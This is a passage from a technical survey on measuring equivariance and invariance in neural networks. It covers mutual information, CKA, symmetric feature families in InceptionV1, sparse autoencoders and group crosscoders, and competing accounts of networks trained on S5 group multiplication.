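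Some of the rise in invariance may come from the shrinking feature maps. A 5% shift moves an image with 32 pixels per side by 1.6 pixels, but a feature map with four positions per side by only a fifth of a position. A layer this coarse can look invariant because the transformation barely moves its features.

Training on transformed copies raised the equivariance score in deep layers from about 0.4 to 0.6 and the invariance score in the deepest layer from about 0.3 to 0.4. This augmentation therefore increased invariance without discarding positions.

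Segmentation networks have an encoder, which shrinks the grid, and a decoder, which expands it to mark the objects' pixels. With a plain decoder, the equivariance score fell steadily from layer to layer. In a U-Net, whose skip connections copy early feature maps into the decoder, the score fell and then recovered. Lin and colleagues also trained one encoder for both classification and segmentation. At the end of the encoder, its scores (0.54 for equivariance, 0.22 for invariance) were higher than those of networks trained for either task alone. The classification network scored lowest on both measures, which they attribute to its final pooling over positions, since pooling leaves little need to keep features in place.

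### A test by mutual information

Schlesinger and colleagues drop the requirement that the rule be linear or act on positions. Let Y be a layer's output for a random input and Y′ its output for the transformed input. The *entropy* H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y) is the average information in Y, in bits, and H(Y|Y′) is the part that remains unknown to someone who has seen Y′. The *mutual information* I(Y;Y′) = H(Y) − H(Y|Y′) is what the two outputs share, and dividing it by their average entropy gives the *normalised mutual information* (NMI):

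NMI(Y, Y′) = 2 I(Y;Y′) / (H(Y) + H(Y′)).

If the layer is equivariant, then Y′ = ρ(g)Y, and because the transformation is reversible, Y = ρ(g⁻¹)Y′. Each output determines the other, so H(Y|Y′) and H(Y′|Y) are both 0. The mutual information then equals both H(Y) and H(Y′), and the NMI is 1. So if the NMI is below 1, the layer is not equivariant. The NMI is undefined for a constant output, which is invariant but has no entropy.

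Over the 16 black-and-white 2×2 images, the left-right difference h has an entropy of 2.03 bits, both before and after a quarter-turn. The two values have a joint entropy of 3 bits, so their mutual information is 2.03 + 2.03 − 3 = 1.06 bits. Dividing by 2.03 gives a normalized mutual information (NMI) of 0.52. A half-turn changes h to −h, so each value determines the other and the NMI is 1.

### All 65,536 small images

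Schlesinger and colleagues ran the same kind of test on two standard filters, using all 2¹⁶ = 65,536 4×4 images whose pixels are −1 or 1, so the probabilities are exact. The Laplacian filter compares each pixel with its four neighbours and has the same weights after a quarter-turn. Sobel-X compares left with right. They converted each filter output to zeros and ones by thresholding at the median, then summed each quadrant. A quarter-turn only rearranges the quadrants, so this simplification doesn't break the symmetry.

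| Turn | NMI, Laplacian | NMI, Sobel-X |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 1.000 | 0.195 |
| 180° | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 270° | 1.000 | 0.195 |

When the image is rotated by 180°, Sobel-X's output rotates with it and also changes sign. A measure that assumed the output only rotates would give a large error. The NMI is 1, and computing it doesn't require specifying the sign change.

Adding up the quadrants also keeps the number of different outputs small, which is essential. As a control, Schlesinger and colleagues shuffled the pairs, so that each output was paired with the turned output of another image. For the Laplacian with quadrant sums, the true pairs shared 7.3 bits and the shuffled pairs 0.8. Without the sums, the Laplacian has 45,707 different outputs, and even shuffled pairs share 14.4 bits. When they left out the filter altogether, every image had its own output, and true and shuffled pairs both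 shared exactly 16 bits, because when no output occurs twice, each output determines its partner under any pairing.

Fine resolution also flatters Sobel-X. The share of its information that survives a quarter-turn rises from 0.195 with quadrant sums to 0.510 without them.

In a real network, two photographs almost never produce exactly the same activations in a layer. The layer is therefore injective on the data and passes the test whether or not it respects the symmetry. Even a pass on every possible input proves only that some output action exists, as Sun's condition requires, and every injective function has such an action.

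### Centred kernel alignment

For real networks, Schlesinger and colleagues therefore switch to *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) to compare representations from different networks. It compares patterns of similarity among images. Let X be a table with one row per image and one column per neuron, with each column shifted to have a mean of 0, and let Y be the same table for the transformed images. The matrix K = XXᵀ contains the inner product of every pair of rows in X, and L = YYᵀ does the same for Y. CKA is the cosine of the angle between these two matrices, treated as long lists of numbers:

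CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖).

If the output action is orthogonal, it preserves the inner product of any two rows, so K = L and CKA is 1. A lower value therefore proves that the layer has no orthogonal output action. Schlesinger and colleagues prove this for linear CKA, the version above, and for any other similarity measure that orthogonal maps leave unchanged.

The four turns of (1,2; 3,4) show how much CKA depends on whether the output action is orthogonal. For the pair (h, v), whose output action is a rotation, CKA is 1. For h alone, it is 0. For the pair (h, w), with w = h + v, the output action is linear but stretches some directions, and CKA is only 2/7 ≈ 0.29. SVCCA, an older related measure, avoids this problem because invertible linear maps leave it unchanged, as *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) points out. But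 its correlations are too high when a layer has nearly as many neurons as there are test images, which is why Schlesinger and colleagues chose CKA.

They defend the orthogonality assumption with a fact from representation theory. For any compact group, including all the rotation groups here, some change of coordinates makes a linear output action orthogonal. Replacing w with v is such a change, but CKA uses the coordinates that training produced. The rules that Shahverdi and colleagues derive for Tanh layers are orthogonal, but those for attention heads need not be. ReLU neurons can violate the assumption too. If the second of two neurons has the first's weights, half-turned and doubled, then a half-turn of the input changes their values from (p, q) to (q/2, 2p), and this map is not orthogonal.

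### Relabelling and lost detail

Schlesinger and colleagues also tested CKA by randomly relabelling the Laplacian's outputs, with a different new value for each old one. This destroys no information, and the share of mutual information stayed at 1.000, but CKA fell almost to the level for shuffled pairs. They count this as equivariance that CKA fails to detect. It could equally count in CKA's favour, because the output action after random relabelling is no more than a lookup table, and that kind of equivariance explains nothing about the layer.

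In another test, they combined linear features with squared ones, which are common in real networks. The share of mutual information was again 1.000, and linear CKA was 0.74 for the Laplacian, compared with 0.007 for Sobel-X. The best linear rule left a relative error of about 0.7. The CKA values clearly separate the two filters, but the proof, applied strictly, shows only that the Laplacian's output action is not orthogonal. In practice, CKA serves as a graded score, and no theorem establishes what a value such as 0.74 means.

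CKA can also stay high when equivariance gets worse. Schlesinger and colleagues rotated a steerable network's input by an angle that doesn't fit the pixel grid and kept only some positions of the feature map. The resulting aliasing raised the true equivariance error, which they could calculate because they knew the output action, from 0.134 to 0.217. With blurring first, the error was 0.153. CKA stayed at about 0.999 throughout because aliasing changed each feature slightly but left the similarities among images almost intact. CKA would therefore be a poor replacement for the Lie derivative in the previous section's studies of aliasing.

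### Networks whose symmetry is known

Steerable networks make a good test case because their designers choose the output action. Schlesinger and colleagues built several, each equivariant to a different group of rotations, and rotated the input in half-degree steps. For each network, 1 − CKA fell to zero at the angles in its group and rose between them. The peaks ranged from 0.04 for the network with 16 rotations to 0.51 for the one with none. The local equivariance error (LEE), which assumes that hidden features move across the image as pixels do, stayed high at every angle, even for the network that is equivariant to all rotations.

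They also compared measures on point clouds, including LieGG, which searches for transformations that leave the output unchanged. They divided the LEE by the size of the output. Lower numbers mean more equivariance in every column.

| Network | LieGG symmetry variance | LEE | 1 − CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivariant by design | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Perceptron, trained on rotated copies | 0.058 | 0.370 | 0.009 |
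| Perceptron, trained without them | 0.068 | 0.641 | 0.042 |
| Perceptron, untrained | 0.170 | 0.252 | 0.460 |

The LEE ranks the exactly equivariant network last and the untrained one first. The LEE would be 1 for features that turn with the input like arrows if it were computed as though they stayed fixed. When an arrow turns through a small angle, its tip moves by its length times that angle, so the rate of change equals the arrow's length. The untrained network does well because its output hardly responds to any change in its input, including rotation.

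LieGG gives the correct order here, but it assumes that the output is invariant. For a network whose output rotates with the input, LieGG's symmetry variance was 0.44, while 1 − CKA was again zero.

These results count against using the LEE in hidden layers whose channels mix. They don't undermine Gruver and colleagues' survey, which applied the LEE to classifiers' outputs, where its assumption is correct.

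### The objection to SEIS

Schlesinger and colleagues raise a similar objection to SEIS. The method detects features that move across the grid, but when a steerable network's true output action also mixes channels, the equivariance score drops and SEIS counts the information as destroyed.

The pair (h, v) shows why. Let h and v be two channels of a layer whose grid has only one position. A quarter-turn of the image changes (h, v) to (−v, h), so (−2, −4) becomes (4, −2). SEIS treats the channels as separate observations, so it pairs −2 with 4 and −4 with −2, and the products, −8 and 8, cancel. This happens for every image, because −hv + vh = 0. Over the four turns of (1,2; 3,4), the correlation is therefore exactly 0, and SEIS gives the pair an equivariance score of 0 even though the pair is exactly equivariant.

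The SEIS paper predates this criticism by eight months and doesn't address it. Lin and colleagues set out to measure whether features keep their spatial structure, and the validation supports their method for that narrower purpose. But they also present the equivariance score as a way to tell lost information from re-encoded information, and it can't do that when the re-encoding involves channels.

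The problem may extend to ordinary networks. In the family of curve detectors that Olah and colleagues found, rotating the image shifts activity from one channel to another. Such shifts could partly explain the falling equivariance scores in ResNet-18's deeper layers, though rotating the images by at most 15° would limit the shifts.

### Trained networks with and without augmentation

Schlesinger and colleagues then applied CKA to networks with no built-in rotational symmetry, including convolutional networks, vision transformers, U-Nets and perceptrons. The tasks were classifying images, colouring grey photographs, and predicting fluid flow and mechanical stress, the last two on grids and point clouds. They trained each combination ten times with rotated copies in the training data and ten times without, and compared the layers' values for original and rotated test inputs.

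Augmentation raised CKA in the final layer on most tasks. In the point-cloud comparison above, it cut 1 − CKA from 0.042 to 0.009. Colouring was the exception. Schlesinger and colleagues suggest this is because colour depends more on texture than on position, but they don't test this explanation.

Comparing networks of the same architecture removes some of the uncertainty about CKA, since any departure from orthogonality may affect both networks alike. The effects could still differ, because augmentation could change the coordinates a layer uses. For instance, it could make the sizes of neurons' responses more equal and so raise CKA without making the output action any more exact.

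CKA also doesn't distinguish invariance from other kinds of equivariance, since leaving every value unchanged is an orthogonal action too. A classifier's last layers tend to place images of the same class close together, so if augmentation teaches the network to recognise rotated cats, their representations move closer to those of upright cats and CKA rises. A higher score in the final layer is then evidence that the network classifies rotated images better, but not that any earlier layer has a rule for rotation.

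## Symmetric features found inside trained image networks

A score such as CKA describes a whole layer, so it can't show which feature responds in place of another when the image is rotated. Olah and colleagues looked for such features by inspecting the neurons of InceptionV1, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. Its design makes it equivariant only to shifts, so any other symmetry among its neurons comes from training.

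### Rotated, mirrored and recoloured neurons

InceptionV1 has many families of symmetric features besides the ten curve detectors mentioned earlier. Line detectors and hatched-texture detectors both come in rotated copies. The line detectors repeat after 180°, because a half-turn doesn't change a line's orientation, and the texture detectors repeat after 90°. Rotated copies are most common in the early layers. Mirrored pairs, such as one neuron for left-facing dog snouts and another for right-facing ones, become more common in the middle layers. Circle detectors come in many sizes, with small ones in early layers and large ones in later layers.

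Some families of features vary in two ways. Colour-contrast detectors, for example, vary in hue and orientation. Each responds to one hue on one side of its receptive field and the opposite hue on the other. Rotating the image by 180° swaps the two hues, and so does replacing every hue with its opposite. Doing both restores the original pattern, so the family has half as many distinct members as there are combinations of hue and orientation.

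Other relations on the list are looser. One neuron responds to short-snouted dog heads and another to long-snouted ones, but no simple operation on the pixels turns a photograph of one into a photograph of the other. Olah and colleagues concede that this isn't equivariance in the classical sense. Some families are also missing copies, so the group-theoretic definition holds for them at best approximately.

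### Testing the curve detectors

Olah and colleagues found the families by hand, but a researcher who suspects a family can test for it directly. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) took photographs that strongly activate one curve detector, rotated them and recorded the responses of all ten detectors. As one neuron's response faded, the response of the neuron for the next orientation rose. They got the same result with computer-drawn curves, which also let them vary radius and colour. Colour made little difference. The best drawings raised a neuron's activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average.

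The drawings also showed that the family of neurons is not exactly equivariant. The family covers the orientations unevenly, with two large gaps and some smaller ones. Barely perceptible changes in a curve's angle or radius could shift a neuron's activation by several standard deviations.

The rotation test doesn't establish that the neurons respond only to curves. To check this for one neuron, Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly the neuron responded to them. The images he labelled as curves or imperfect curves accounted for 55% of its expected activation. Cammarata and colleagues report that many of the other images contained faint curves he had missed, but they don't rule out that the neuron has a rare second function.

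Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, set a network's weights by hand, using what they had learned about how InceptionV1 detects curves. Across a range of radii and orientations, the hand-built network's neurons responded to drawn curves approximately as InceptionV1's curve detectors do. This is stronger evidence for their account of the algorithm than well-chosen examples would be, because a badly wrong account would probably have produced the wrong responses.

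There is much less evidence for most other families. Olah and colleagues write that the vast majority of early features seem to be equivariant to rotation, hue, scale or a combination of these, but they don't report how many neurons they assigned to families, how closely the copies match, or how many near-copies to expect by chance. Bruintjes and colleagues, who praise the work as "meticulous manual investigations", developed the correlation measure described earlier partly to quantify such symmetries.

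### How symmetric weights shorten a description

The weights between families repeat too. Each late curve detector receives positive weights from earlier curve detectors with the same orientation and negative weights from those with the opposite orientation. This pattern rotates along with the detectors. If T replaces every neuron with its rotated copy, the weight from neuron a to neuron b satisfies

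W(a → b) = W(Ta → Tb).

An equivariant linear layer must obey this condition exactly, whereas in InceptionV1 training produced it only approximately.

Four early and four late curve detectors, each set spaced 90° apart, have 16 connections between them. Each connection is a 5×5 patch of weights, so the circuit has 400 weights in all. If the symmetry were exact, patches joining detectors at the same relative angle would be rotated copies of each other, and four patches, or 100 weights, would describe the whole circuit.

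Circuits are simpler when only their inputs or only their outputs come in different orientations. High-low frequency detectors respond to fine detail on one side of their view and coarse detail on the other. Detectors of different orientations all combine the same two groups of earlier neurons, one for fine detail and one for coarse, through rotated copies of the same weight pattern. In another circuit, the inputs vary instead. Colour-contrast detectors in many orientations feed into a neuron that responds to a purple centre surrounded by green, whichever way the image is turned. The weights from these detectors are also rotated copies of one pattern.

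Olah and colleagues compare such a family to a function that appears many times in a program's code, which a reader needs to understand only once. They acknowledge that one copy may be wired slightly differently, which a description by template would miss. They also selected neurons with clean, simple connections for their diagrams of curve and hue circuits, so the diagrams don't show how well the template fits the rest of a family.

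To see which features form when an architecture enforces the symmetry, they trained a network loosely based on InceptionV1. Half of its neurons came in 16 rotated copies, and the other half were invariant to rotation. In mixed3b, the layer where InceptionV1 has its ten curve detectors, the new network learned counterparts of InceptionV1's detectors for curves, object boundaries, sharp bends and parted fur. They count this as a successful prediction. The architecture guaranteed the rotated copies, so the informative result is that the network learned familiar patterns. But they judged the resemblance by eye, and they hadn't tuned the network, whose test accuracy they call "abysmal".

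### Sparse autoencoders

Studying neurons one at a time works badly when a neuron responds to several unrelated features. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If two connected neurons each respond to five features, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations. The paper attributes such neurons to *superposition*, in which a network spreads each feature over several neurons and so represents more features than it has neurons.

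A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network that tries to recover these features from the activations of one layer. Its encoder turns the activations x into a list of feature values fᵢ(x), usually longer than x. None of the values is negative and most are zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the activations as

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ,

where b is a constant and the direction dᵢ is the pattern of neuron activity that belongs to feature i. If the directions have length 1, training can minimise

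‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x),

where x̂ is the reconstruction and λ sets the price of using features. Another version, called TopK, keeps only the K largest feature values and sets the rest to zero.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE can rebuild the activations (3, 4) exactly as 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, or as 5 times the third. The penalty is 7λ for the first solution and 5λ for the second, so training favours the solution with one feature. Someone who looked only at the first neuron would see it respond to both the first and the third feature.

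Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on five early layers of InceptionV1. In the layer mixed3b, some SAE features closely matched the known curve detectors, while others responded to curves at orientations between theirs. One neuron that responds to curves in two very different orientations split mainly into three features, one for each orientation and one for both. With a higher sparsity penalty (λ), the feature for both orientations weakened and the other two grew stronger.

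The family of curve features is therefore larger than the family of curve neurons, and Cammarata and colleagues saw gaps partly because they looked at neurons. Gorton presents these findings as examples and gives no systematic evidence that they are typical. The double curve also shows how much the features depend on λ, which the researcher chooses.

### Why a plain autoencoder learns each orientation separately

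SAEs can't represent one feature as a rotated copy of another. Suppose an upright object produces the activations (h, v) = (1, 0) in the 2×2 image example. A quarter-turn takes (h, v) to (−v, h), so the turned copies produce (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Feature values can't be negative, so even (1, 0) and (−1, 0) need separate directions. The SAE therefore needs four features for one object, and its list of directions doesn't record that all four represent the same object.

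A layer with 100 such objects would need 400 features. Erdogan and Lucic (2025) argue in *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders* that a smaller sparse autoencoder learns mixtures that match none of the true features, while a larger one learns directions that overlap heavily and are harder to interpret.

### Group crosscoders

Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, ties the copies together during training. The method extends the crosscoder, an SAE that Lindsey and colleagues had designed to find matching features across several layers or models. A group crosscoder instead matches features across transformed versions of the same image. The encoder receives the layer's activations x₀ for the original image only, and the decoder predicts the activations for all its versions at once:

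x̂ = W_d ReLU(W_e x₀ + b_e) + b_d.

Each feature's direction therefore consists of blocks, one for each transformation.

Gorton applied this to mixed3b with a group of 32 transformations, made up of 16 rotations in steps of 22.5° and the same 16 combined with a reflection. The training data came from single positions in the feature maps, which Gorton tracked as the image rotated. Gorton excluded positions near the edge because rotation can move them outside the image.

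With four quarter-turns, the feature for the upright object in the last example has the blocks (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0), (0, −1). The feature for the same object lying on its side has the blocks (0, 1), (−1, 0), (0, −1), (1, 0). The cosine similarity of the two lists is 0, but moving the last block of the second list to the front raises it to 1. Gorton therefore measures the similarity of two features as the highest cosine similarity over all rearrangements of the blocks that correspond to a transformation in the group.

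Comparing the blocks within a single feature shows that feature's symmetry. The diagonal difference a + d − b − c changes sign at every quarter-turn, so its blocks are 1, −1, 1, −1, which repeat after a half-turn. In mixed3b, Gorton found that the blocks of a line feature also repeated after a half-turn, while those of a curve feature repeated only after a full turn. No one had to specify the line feature's symmetry for the comparison to show it, but the evidence is limited to similarity plots for three features.

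Gorton also mapped the features of a group crosscoder and a plain SAE, placing similar features close together. The crosscoder features formed clusters that largely matched the families researchers had proposed by hand, while the families in the SAE map blended into one another. But the crosscoder map used a similarity measure that allowed for rotations and reflections, whereas the SAE map used ordinary cosine similarity, under which a feature and its rotated copy count as unrelated in the example above. The clearer clusters may therefore come from the measure as much as from the features. Gorton gives no score for how well either map matches the known families.

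A crosscoder also produces a block for every transformation, even when the layer has no output action. The left-right difference h has no output action, so the crosscoder would store an average of the values h takes after the turn, and this block would look as orderly as a correct one. The prediction error for each transformation would reveal the problem, but Gorton doesn't report that error.

The number of copies may be partly arbitrary. Gorton mentions evidence that curve features form a continuous family. If they do, the ten neurons or 16 rotations are only samples from that family.

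### Equivariant sparse autoencoders

The decoder of a group crosscoder grows with the group, since every feature needs a block for each transformation. Erdogan and Lucic, in work first released in November 2025 and later revised, replace the blocks with one matrix that all features share. They assume that when the image undergoes a transformation g, the layer's activations ψ change by a matrix ρ(g):

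ψ(gx) = ρ(g) ψ(x) = Σᵢ zᵢ(x) ρ(g) Dᵢ.

The feature values zᵢ stay the same, and only the directions Dᵢ rotate. In the example, a single feature with direction (1, 0) is enough. If the object lies on its side, the encoder should still output 1 for that feature. The decoder then gives (1, 0), which the matrix with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0) rotates to the actual activations (0, 1).

Training has two independent parts. The first makes the SAE approximately invariant, with one version of each image serving as the standard. Erdogan and Lucic tried three losses:

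- The *canonical* loss requires the SAE to reconstruct the activations of the standard version from those of any turned copy.
- The *latent* loss requires it to reconstruct the standard version from itself, and penalises differences between the feature values of the two versions.
- The *output* loss is similar but penalises differences between the two reconstructions.

The second part fits a matrix M so that applying it p times to the activations for x predicts the activations when x is rotated by p quarter-turns. This is similar to the maps Lenc and Vedaldi fitted, except that powers of one matrix have to account for every rotation. For groups with reflections, a second matrix accounts for the flip.

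### How linear the changes are

Erdogan and Lucic use R² to measure how well M predicts the activations of rotated images, where 1 is a perfect prediction. As a baseline, they computed R² for predicting that the activations don't change. The last column below, calculated from their figures for quarter-turns, shows the share of the baseline's squared error that M removes.

| Network | R², no change | R², learned matrix | Error removed |
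|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, drawn shapes | 0.176 | 0.993 | 99% |
| Perceptron, drawn shapes | 0.668 | 0.998 | 99% |
| ImageNet vision transformer, drawn shapes | 0.950 | 0.981 | 62% |
| Galaxy classifier | 0.908 | 0.942 | 37% |
| Blood-cell model | 0.777 | 0.883 | 48% |

The result is strong evidence for the linear hypothesis in the convolutional network. Rotating the input by 90 degrees changes the network's activations drastically, and one matrix predicts almost all of the change. However, the network is a small autoencoder trained to reproduce rotated drawings of eight shapes.

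The vision transformer's 0.981 is almost as good, but it is much less informative because predicting no change already gives 0.950. For the two scientific models, M removes less than half of the baseline's error. In the galaxy network, a single linear rule captures only about a third of how the activations change when a galaxy is rotated.

Researchers could also learn from the fitted M itself by splitting it into irreducible pieces, the kind that Schur's lemma concerns, but Erdogan and Lucic don't do this.

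### Probes on artificial data

They first tested the SAEs on artificial activations with known features. Each activation was a list of 16 numbers, made by adding together a few features from a set of up to 32. A known matrix turned each feature into four orientations, so a plain SAE had to learn up to 128 directions in a 16-dimensional space. With many features, the equivariant SAEs recovered the true directions better than plain SAEs and group crosscoders, and were better at detecting when a feature was active, but their reconstructions were worse. The data were built to obey the linear hypothesis, so the test shows that the method works when the hypothesis is true. The test also used a convenient standard orientation for each feature. When the standard orientations were chosen at random, the results varied more and were slightly worse.

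For real activations, Erdogan and Lucic used *probes*, classifiers that predict a property of the image from the SAE's output. On the drawn shapes, the probes predicted whether a shape was present and whether it was in a given orientation, a given position or both. The table gives the probes' F1 scores for the best plain SAE and the best equivariant one, with each probe limited to either one or 16 features. An F1 score of 1 means that the probe found every positive example without false alarms. The plain SAEs include the archetypal SAE, which builds its directions from averages of actual activations.

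| Question | Plain, 1 feature | Equivariant, 1 feature | Plain, 16 features | Equivariant, 16 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.357 | 0.465 | 0.829 | 0.872 |
| Shape and orientation | 0.094 | 0.465 | 0.806 | 0.891 |
| Shape and position | 0.022 | 0.112 | 0.629 | 0.665 |
| Shape, position and orientation | 0.008 | 0.103 | 0.689 | 0.736 |

These figures are averages over three networks for quarter-turns and K = 8. The equivariant SAEs do better in every comparison here. But when Erdogan and Lucic added reflections, a large plain SAE did better than the equivariant SAEs on shape and position with 16 features (0.639 against 0.599).

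The equivariant SAE's biggest advantages are in the second row, and they may be partly an artefact. With one feature, when the probe must also identify the orientation, the plain SAE's score falls from 0.357 to 0.094, while the equivariant SAE's stays at 0.465. For these probes, Erdogan and Lucic used reconstructions that M had turned back into the image's actual orientation. Applying M the right number of times requires knowing how far the image was turned, which their equations treat as given. If the probes received reconstructions made this way, the experimenter supplied the orientation, whereas a plain SAE had to extract it from the activations. The advantage is much smaller in the first row, which is a fairer comparison because the presence of a shape doesn't depend on its orientation.

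### Galaxies, blood cells and worse reconstructions

The tests on scientific images avoid this problem, because the labels don't depend on orientation and the probes used only the feature values. One set contained 10,000 images of galaxies in four classes, and the other contained 41,906 images of single blood cells in 18 classes. Probes on equivariant SAEs were more accurate than probes on the alternatives for both sets.

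Probes on the equivariant SAEs' features were not more accurate than probes on the network's raw activations. On the galaxies, their accuracy matched that of the raw-activation probes when they used more features, but Erdogan and Lucic report no such match for the blood cells. They acknowledge that raw activations often do better, and they use probes only to compare SAEs with one another. An SAE might still be useful if its features are easier to understand, but probe accuracy doesn't measure that.

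Reconstruction quality gives a different ranking. On the shapes, equivariant SAEs had lower errors than plain SAEs of the same size for the perceptron and the convolutional network, but higher errors for the vision transformer. On galaxies and blood cells, they generally did worse than plain SAEs. Erdogan and Lucic conclude that reconstruction is a poor guide to how useful features are.

That conclusion is reasonable for classifying galaxies, but the missing part of the activations matters for explaining the network, because later layers may use it. Some of the loss may also come from the linear hypothesis. M leaves about 6% of the variance unexplained for the galaxy model and 12% for the blood-cell model, and a reconstruction that uses M to restore the orientation also contains these errors.

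Invariant features are also good for predicting invariant labels because the losses train the SAE to ignore orientation, which is irrelevant to a galaxy's class. This has little to do with the network. Erdogan and Lucic kept the encoder to two layers so that it couldn't perform complex computations, but a two-layer encoder can still combine four orientations that the original layer keeps separate. The invariance of the features therefore comes partly from the SAE, particularly for the convolutional network, where a quarter-turn changes the activations so much.

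Choosing among the three losses is also difficult in practice. The canonical and output losses gave the best probes on galaxies, and the latent loss gave the best on blood cells. A researcher without labels to test against would have little basis for choosing.

None of the experiments involved people trying to understand a feature. For the shapes, the probes were sets of 100 decision trees, each up to six questions deep, which can use features that nobody could describe. Erdogan and Lucic leave labelling features with the help of M to future work.

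## Small networks trained on group operations

Nobody has a list of the true features of a galaxy classifier, so Erdogan and Lucic could only judge their autoencoders indirectly. Some researchers therefore study networks on a task for which they can list every input and calculate every correct answer. The network receives two elements x and y of a finite group and must output their product xy. Even on this task, two teams that examined the same kind of network disagreed about how it works.

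### From two elements to 120

For the group C4, the task is to add angles. A turn of 180° followed by one of 90° makes 270°. The network isn't told that its inputs are angles. It sees them as unrelated symbols, gives every possible answer z a score, and outputs the answer with the highest score. With one hidden layer, the score is

score(z) = c(z) + Σᵢ uᵢ(z) ReLU(lᵢ(x) + rᵢ(y)).

Each neuron i has three tables of learned numbers: l for the left input, r for the right input and u for the answers. The constant c(z) depends only on the answer.

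The group C2 is a simple example of how addition and ReLUs can compute a product. Its two elements can be represented by s = 1 and s = −1. The neurons ReLU(s(x) − s(y)) and ReLU(s(y) − s(x)) then add up to |s(x) − s(y)|, which is 0 if the inputs are equal and 2 if they differ. Subtracting this from 1 gives s(x)s(y).

The main test case is S5, the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. The order of two rearrangements matters, and xy means y first, then x. There are 120² = 14,400 pairs, and the network trains on only some of them. It first memorises those and much later begins to answer the others correctly, a delay known as *grokking*.

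### The representation account

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, propose that the network uses a linear representation ρ, which assigns a matrix to each group element. The network looks up ρ(x) and ρ(y), multiplies them to get ρ(xy), and scores each answer z by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(xy)ρ(z⁻¹). When z = xy, this product is the identity matrix, which has the largest trace.

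For C4, ρ can be the 2×2 rotation matrices, and the trace is twice the cosine of the angle between xy and z. If xy is 270°, the answers 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° score 0, −2, 0 and 2. Earlier work had found this algorithm in networks that add numbers modulo 113, which is the same task for a cyclic group of 113 elements.

S5 has seven irreducible representations, two of which matter most here. The *sign* is 1 for rearrangements made from an even number of swaps and −1 for the rest. The *standard representation* has four dimensions, and its trace is the number of objects that a rearrangement leaves in place, minus 1. An answer z therefore scores the number of objects that z and xy move to the same place, minus 1. The right answer scores 4, and a wrong one scores at most 2 because two different rearrangements move at least two objects to different places.

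Chughtai and colleagues examined one S5 network in detail:

- The traces of the sign and standard representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the scores. The other representations contributed nothing.
- The input tables could have varied in 120 independent ways but used only 17, one for the sign and 16 for the entries of the standard representation's 4×4 matrices.
- Of the 128 neurons, 119 used only the standard representation and seven only the sign. The other two never fired.
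- Removing the standard representation's ρ(xy) from the hidden layer raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than giving all 120 answers equal probability (4.79). Removing ρ(x) and ρ(y) changed nothing.

Networks trained on six other groups learned the same algorithm, but the representations they used varied with the random starting weights. S5 networks learned the standard representation much more often than its product with the sign representation, which puzzled the researchers because both have four dimensions.

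### The coset account

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained 128 S5 networks of the same design. Except for the sign, they found no evidence that the networks multiply matrices. Instead, a typical neuron used only one fact about each input. This is their example:

| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l(x), if x moves the object in this place to place 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
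| r(y), if y moves the object in place 5 to this place | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Suppose y moves an object from place 5 to place 2. If x then moves it from place 2 to place 1, the sum l + r is 2 − 2 = 0. If x instead fills place 1 from place 4, the sum is −2 − 2 = −4. The sum is 0 exactly when xy moves the object in place 5 to place 1. ReLU discards negative sums, so a second neuron with the opposite signs has to detect them. When either neuron fires, it lowers the score of every answer that moves the object in place 5 to place 1. There are 25 such pairs of places, and together they identify xy.

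The rearrangements that leave the object in place 1 where it is form a subgroup. Combining all of them with one fixed rearrangement gives a *coset*, such as the set of all rearrangements that move an object from place 2 to place 1. Most neurons were nearly constant on each coset of some subgroup. In 126 of the 128 networks, removing the neurons without this pattern left the accuracy unchanged.

Stander and colleagues also altered the networks to test their account. If all that matters is whether l + r is zero, reversing the signs of both tables shouldn't affect accuracy, but reversing only one should ruin it. Accuracy was 100% with both reversed and 0% with one reversed. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value reduced the loss from about 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹³, which they say the representation account doesn't predict.

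### Why the scores can't settle the dispute

Both accounts give the right answer for every input and predict similar scores. The trace of the standard representation is the number of objects that z and xy move to the same place, which is also the number of cosets of the form "from place i to place j" that contain both z and xy. Stander and colleagues make the same point more generally, so a high correlation between scores and traces supports both accounts.

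The accounts disagree about the intermediate steps, and each leaves something unexplained. The matrix multiplication account gives no reason for neurons to be constant on cosets. The coset account doesn't explain why each neuron uses only one representation, since a function that is constant on cosets usually mixes several.

### One circuit behind both accounts

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found a structure that accounts for both patterns. The four-dimensional space of the standard representation contains five evenly spaced points, and every rearrangement of the five objects permutes them. For S4, the corresponding points are the corners of a tetrahedron. Each neuron belongs to a pair of points, b and b′, and all neurons in a circuit share one direction a. Up to scale, the neuron's tables are

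l(x) = b·ρ(x)a, r(y) = −a·ρ(y)b′, u(z) = −b·ρ(z)b′.

These tables are weighted sums of matrix entries, as Chughtai and colleagues observed. They are also constant on cosets, because ρ(y)b′ is always one of the five points, and which one depends only on where y moves a single object. The neuron in the table above has this form. Its b and b′ are the points for places 1 and 5, and a has the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 at the five points. Wu and colleagues prove that any table fitting both descriptions has this form.

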